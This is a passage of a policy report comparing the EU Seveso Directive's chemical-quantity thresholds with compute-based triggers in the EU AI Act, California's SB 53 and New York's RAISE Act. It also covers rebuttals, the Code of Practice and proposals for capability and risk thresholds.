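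In 2021, Actu-Environnement reported that the Commission planned to use data for 2019 to 2022 to decide in 2023 whether to review the law's scope again. In its report on those years, published in September 2025, the Commission promised better enforcement, simpler reporting, more exchange between countries and work on new risks, but no revision of Annex I.

Three months later, on 10 December 2025, the Commission presented a package of six proposals to simplify environmental law. The proposals cover the circular economy, industrial installations, geospatial data and permits, according to the European Parliament's *Proposal for a regulation amending the EU Batteries Regulation*, a page that follows the package through the legislature. One of them amends the law on batteries, but it concerns simplification and administrative burden. The proposal on industrial installations would amend four directives,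 not including the Seveso Directive, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

In July 2026, on the fiftieth anniversary of the Seveso accident, the Commission cited Rouen and Leverkusen as proof that risks remain. The Brussels Times' *Seveso disaster’s legacy persists as EU vows tougher safety rules* (2026) reported that the Commission promised to keep the framework "fit for purpose" as industry and security conditions change. Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall spoke of new technologies and the need to "anticipate emerging threats", according to *Seveso disaster*, an article on the same statement by the Italian news agency AgenSIR. Neither article mentions new threshold quantities, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed any by October 2026.

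## How closely do AI rules triggered by training compute follow this structure?

Like the Seveso Directive, the EU's AI Act uses an easily measured quantity to put an AI model into a class with heavier duties, then requires the company behind the model to assess and reduce the risks. The quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. But the AI Act lets the company argue that its model does not belong in the class, and lets the European Commission change the threshold without new legislation. These parallels come from reading the two laws side by side, not from a published comparison.

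### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

A general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act calls a company that puts such a model on the EU market a provider. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for the Act describes these as models that could significantly affect the EU market through their reach or through harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

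A model belongs in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act also sets a threshold for training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, in its online edition of the Act, the law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP.

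Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about 5,300 such chips would need ten weeks to reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips for a run of that size would cost about $7 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

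Besides the main training run, a recital of the Act counts the compute used for synthetic data generation and for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after the main run. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out because it usually added only about 1% to the compute, and companies repeat it many times for the same model. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can raise a model's capabilities as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. Developers now use far more compute for this later training, so the Act's broader count makes more difference than it did.

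The AI Act also has something like a lower tier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10²³ FLOP of training compute, a hundredth of the systemic-risk figure, as an indication that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose. The duties differ, however. A lower-tier Seveso operator must take all necessary measures against accidents, while the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to supply information and respect copyright. Like the Commission's published answers on Seveso, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret either law authoritatively.

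A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. The law firm Freshfields notes that this can require notice before training ends. The Seveso tier calculation likewise includes stock an operator expects to hold.

### Can safeguards rebut the presumption?

The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider contest its model's classification by presenting arguments, with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The Commission must reject arguments that are not substantiated well enough, so the burden of proof is on the provider, as it is on a Seveso operator.

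The article does not mention safeguards. The Commission's FAQ says that a provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it presents no systemic risk "for other reasons", but does not explain what those reasons might be. Law firms' summaries of the guidelines concentrate on capabilities. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) and Freshfields both describe the rebuttal as a demonstration based on the model's capabilities. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that influences the model's actual or expected capabilities.

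The most natural reading is that safeguards outside a model do not affect whether it stays in the class. Suppose two companies train equally capable models with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One screens every question for signs of weapons research and suspends suspicious accounts, while the other does neither. The screening runs on the company's servers and is not a characteristic of the model, so both models would stay in the class.

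Refusals are harder to classify. If a company trains its model to decline questions about nerve agents, that behaviour is arguably one of the model's characteristics. But the model may still contain the information, and someone with a copy might remove the refusals by further training. The phrase "for other reasons" leaves room for a company to argue that refusals count, and the EU Court of Justice would make the final decision.

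The AI Act lets the Commission release a single model from the extra duties by its own decision, and the duties end when it informs the provider. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that postponed its risk assessment while waiting for the answer could already be in breach. The present Seveso Directive can exclude a substance only for all sites at once, through legislation. The closest parallel in Seveso's history is the site-level exemption that the Commission proposed in 2010 and the legislators dropped.

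Rebuttals should also become easier to argue over time. Heim and Koessler reported that the training compute of notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP soon falls behind the most advanced ones. The legal test is whether the model matches them, and its provider can then argue that it no longer does. Heim and Koessler interpret the definition as referring to a moving frontier, and conclude that the threshold would have to move with it. As of 27 July 2026 the threshold had not moved, and the amendments to the Act that took effect that month left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged.

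### What the provider must show

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and mitigate the risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft. These duties also apply to open-source models. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

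The Act does not describe a document like the Seveso safety report. That comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary text with which providers can demonstrate compliance. Those who do not follow the code must show that their own methods are adequate. Its chapter on safety and security requires two main documents:

- **Safety and Security Framework:** this covers the company as a whole. It sets out how the company will identify and assess systemic risks, which levels of risk it will accept, and who is responsible. It resembles the Seveso prevention policy and management system.
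- **Safety and Security Model Report:** this covers one model. The provider describes the model, documents the risks and the measures against them, and justifies its decision to release the model, including the safety margin it has allowed. The report must also say under which conditions that justification would no longer hold.

In its Model Report, a provider can argue that filters on questions and answers, monitoring or restricted access reduce a risk to an acceptable level, much as the operator of a chemical site can point to an automatic valve. The company with the screened service in the earlier example cannot use its filters to leave the class, but it can use them to show that it has reduced its risks enough.

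The code also requires independent outside evaluators in many cases, and the provider must send the Commission the Model Report at about the time it releases the model. A new Seveso site has to wait for the authority's conclusions before it can operate. The AI Act has no such waiting period, so the Commission may still be reading the report while millions of people use the model.

The two systems also differ in who decides what risk is acceptable. Under the code, the provider sets its own acceptance criteria within general requirements. For chemical plants, national authorities and laws largely set the criteria, as with Britain's limits on tolerable risk or France's probability classes. The Commission can challenge a provider's criteria, but it has no equivalent of the decades of accident records behind those limits.

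### The triggers in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European figure. All these developers must publish basic information when they release a new model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

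California's revenue test has no counterpart in the Seveso Directive, under which a family firm with 25 tonnes of chlorine has the same upper-tier duties as a multinational. Heim and Koessler say one advantage of a compute threshold is that it already spares small developers, since large training runs are expensive. California added the revenue test because a less wealthy company can still cross the compute threshold.

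New York's RAISE Act also starts at 10²⁶ operations. Its final version largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 article on the legal site Mondaq. The broadcaster WXXI News reported in October that developers must register from November 2026.

Both laws define catastrophic risk by its outcome. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But that definition does not decide which models the laws cover, so a developer whose model is almost certainly harmless still has the duties if it used enough compute, and neither state offers a rebuttal like the EU's.

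| Feature | Seveso Directive | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Tonnes present or likely to be present | Operations used in training | Operations used in training |
| Heavier duties begin | At each substance's upper-tier quantity | Above 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Company's demonstration | Safety report | Risk assessment and mitigation, usually through a Model Report | Published framework and transparency report |
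| Outside checks | Authority examines the report and inspects the site regularly | Commission can request documents and test models, with no fixed interval | State receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue |
| Way out by argument | None while the stock stays the same | Rebuttal | None |
| Cases below the threshold | Outside the law | Commission can designate a model | Outside the law |
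| Who can change the threshold | Parliament and Council | Commission, by delegated act | State legislature |

The Commission can classify an AI model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Seveso still has the weakness that this power addresses, because no authority can use the Directive to regulate a barn with a few tonnes of fertiliser, however dangerous the barn is. When it designates a model, the Commission must consider criteria such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the training data and the number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

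### Tonnes on site and operations already spent

An operator that stores chlorine can move its site to the lower tier by emptying a tank, but an AI provider cannot lower the compute of a finished model, because that compute has already been used. The provider can choose a smaller training run beforehand or keep the model off the EU market. The Seveso quantities therefore give operators a reason to reduce the hazard at any time in a site's life, while a compute threshold gives providers one only before training.

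The Seveso Directive also sets separate thresholds for many substances and adds up a site's holdings as fractions of those thresholds. The AI Act counts every operation equally, whatever the training data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 came closest to a substance-specific threshold. It set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. His successor revoked the order in January 2025.

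Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the biological threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a low threshold could cover many laboratories. Data quality also matters much more to what these tools can do. Toxicity is easier to turn into a threshold because a laboratory can test a substance once and every site can use the result.

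The AI rules do not add together the compute of a company's separate models either. Five models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would all stay below the European threshold, although their combined compute is 4.5 times that limit. Under Seveso, five chlorine tanks on one site count as one stock. The difference makes sense because one fire can burst all five tanks, whereas five weaker models do not become one strong model just because one company owns them. Their total use could still be large, which is one reason the Commission may consider the number of users.

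The guidelines are more lenient about changes to someone else's model. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which means more than 10²⁵ FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. If Heim and Koessler's estimates are right, a modification using 1% of the original compute could sometimes improve the model as much as training it with five times the compute, and the company that made it would not become a provider.

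The most important difference may be that the tonnage of a chemical on a site physically limits the harm it can do, whereas training compute does not limit the harm a model can do. A site holding twenty tonnes of chlorine cannot release more than twenty tonnes. Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through three correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean greater risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

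Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, while a tonne of chlorine is as poisonous today as it was in 1982. This is a reason to lower the compute threshold over time, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Evaluations may show that models just above the threshold pose little risk. The number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers.

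The AI Act therefore gives the Commission a power it lacks over the Seveso quantities. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and Parliament or the Council can object. This could be much quicker than the two years it took to change the Seveso annex after Toulouse. However, a company planning a long training run cannot be sure the threshold will stay the same. So far the Commission has not used the power to change the compute figure, so in practice the AI Act's threshold has been as fixed as the Seveso quantities.

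### What should compute decide?

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter. A company can calculate it easily and estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can help verify it without seeing the model's design. Cheating is difficult because, with the same methods, a developer who uses less compute normally gets a weaker model. Chemical stock has the same advantage when used as a trigger. Heim and Koessler's own examples of such filters are American contamination limits that trigger an ecological risk assessment, the EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users for very large online platforms, and the EU's data protection law.

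They think compute should trigger notification, evaluation and risk assessment, but should generally not determine which safeguards a company must ultimately adopt. A company may have to take some precautions at first, such as protecting the model from theft, but should be able to drop them if evaluations show that they are unnecessary. They make an exception for thresholds so high that only a few wealthy companies cross them.

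The Seveso Directive meets the first of these wishes, because a site's tier does not prescribe any particular valve or alarm. It does not meet the second, because an upper-tier operator that proves its site is very safe must still keep its safety report up to date. The AI Act comes closer to what Heim and Koessler want, because a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute threshold. They add that the code of practice should vary the required safeguards according to the results of model evaluations.

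In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of the first point but reply that a crude measure is good enough for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Their reply is convincing as long as the duties are light. It becomes weaker if lawmakers attach expensive safeguards to the threshold, or if training methods change so much that small runs produce dangerous models.

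Capability thresholds are the main alternative for the later stage. They describe what a model must not be able to do without stronger protection, such as carrying out a cyberattack on a well-defended target by itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using compute for the first selection and capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safeguards. Risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm, would help to set the capability thresholds. The paper cites the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

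Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for AI too unreliable for the risk thresholds to be used directly, and warn that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low figures. Even the teams that studied the ammonia store disagreed widely, though they had decades of data on pipes and tanks, and there is no comparable record for advanced AI. An estimate of its risks can still show which safeguards matter most, but it would be a weak basis for excusing a company from scrutiny.

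Capability tests also have problems. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that small changes to a test's wording can significantly change a model's score. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A high score can also be ambiguous, since a model that answers biology questions well may be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Nobody can test the finished model until training ends, so a rule that should apply during training needs another trigger.

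*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) treats compute as an initial metric and proposes safety margins as a partial answer. If tests might miss a dangerous ability, the threshold should be well below the point where harm becomes intolerable. By contrast, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry statement in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect indicator for now but calls for an optional route based on capabilities. It opposes relying fully on benchmarks, because models soon reach the top scores and developers keep replacing the tests.

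Anterola and colleagues go furthest towards letting safeguards lower the measured quantity. For misuse, they propose a common threshold in expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack as

harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose criminals attempt a three-step attack 1,000 times a year, and each step succeeds half the time if the earlier ones have. One attempt in eight then succeeds. If each successful attack causes $1 million in harm, the yearly harm is $125 million. If an AI model raises the chance of success at every step to 80%, about 51% of attempts succeed and the yearly harm rises to $512 million, so the model adds $387 million.

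They then multiply the harm by a factor for how the company releases the model. Public access through the company's own servers has a factor of 1, restricted access has a lower factor, and publishing the model for anyone to download can have a higher one, because users can remove its protections. With illustrative factors of 0.5 for restricted access and 1.5 for free download, the model adds about $194 million and $581 million of harm respectively. If the limit were $300 million a year, the restricted release would be below it and the free download above it, although the model and its compute are the same.

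The Seveso tier has never given this credit. Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrative, and the weakest part of their model is the evidence on how much release conditions reduce harm, a weakness that safety reports share. They estimate cybercrime damage without AI at about $500 billion a year, but the figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out correlation between the steps of an attack, the kind of dependence that made the shared level sensor such a serious problem in the ammonia example. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

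Most treaty proposals keep training compute as the trigger but set stricter requirements once a developer crosses the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and some plans add a higher one above which only an international laboratory, or nobody, could train models. They propose a single compute threshold, followed by audits of the model, the company's information security and its management. An international network of safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Like a Seveso authority, the institutes would assess safeguards only after a developer had crossed a quantity threshold, but they could stop a model before it was finished.
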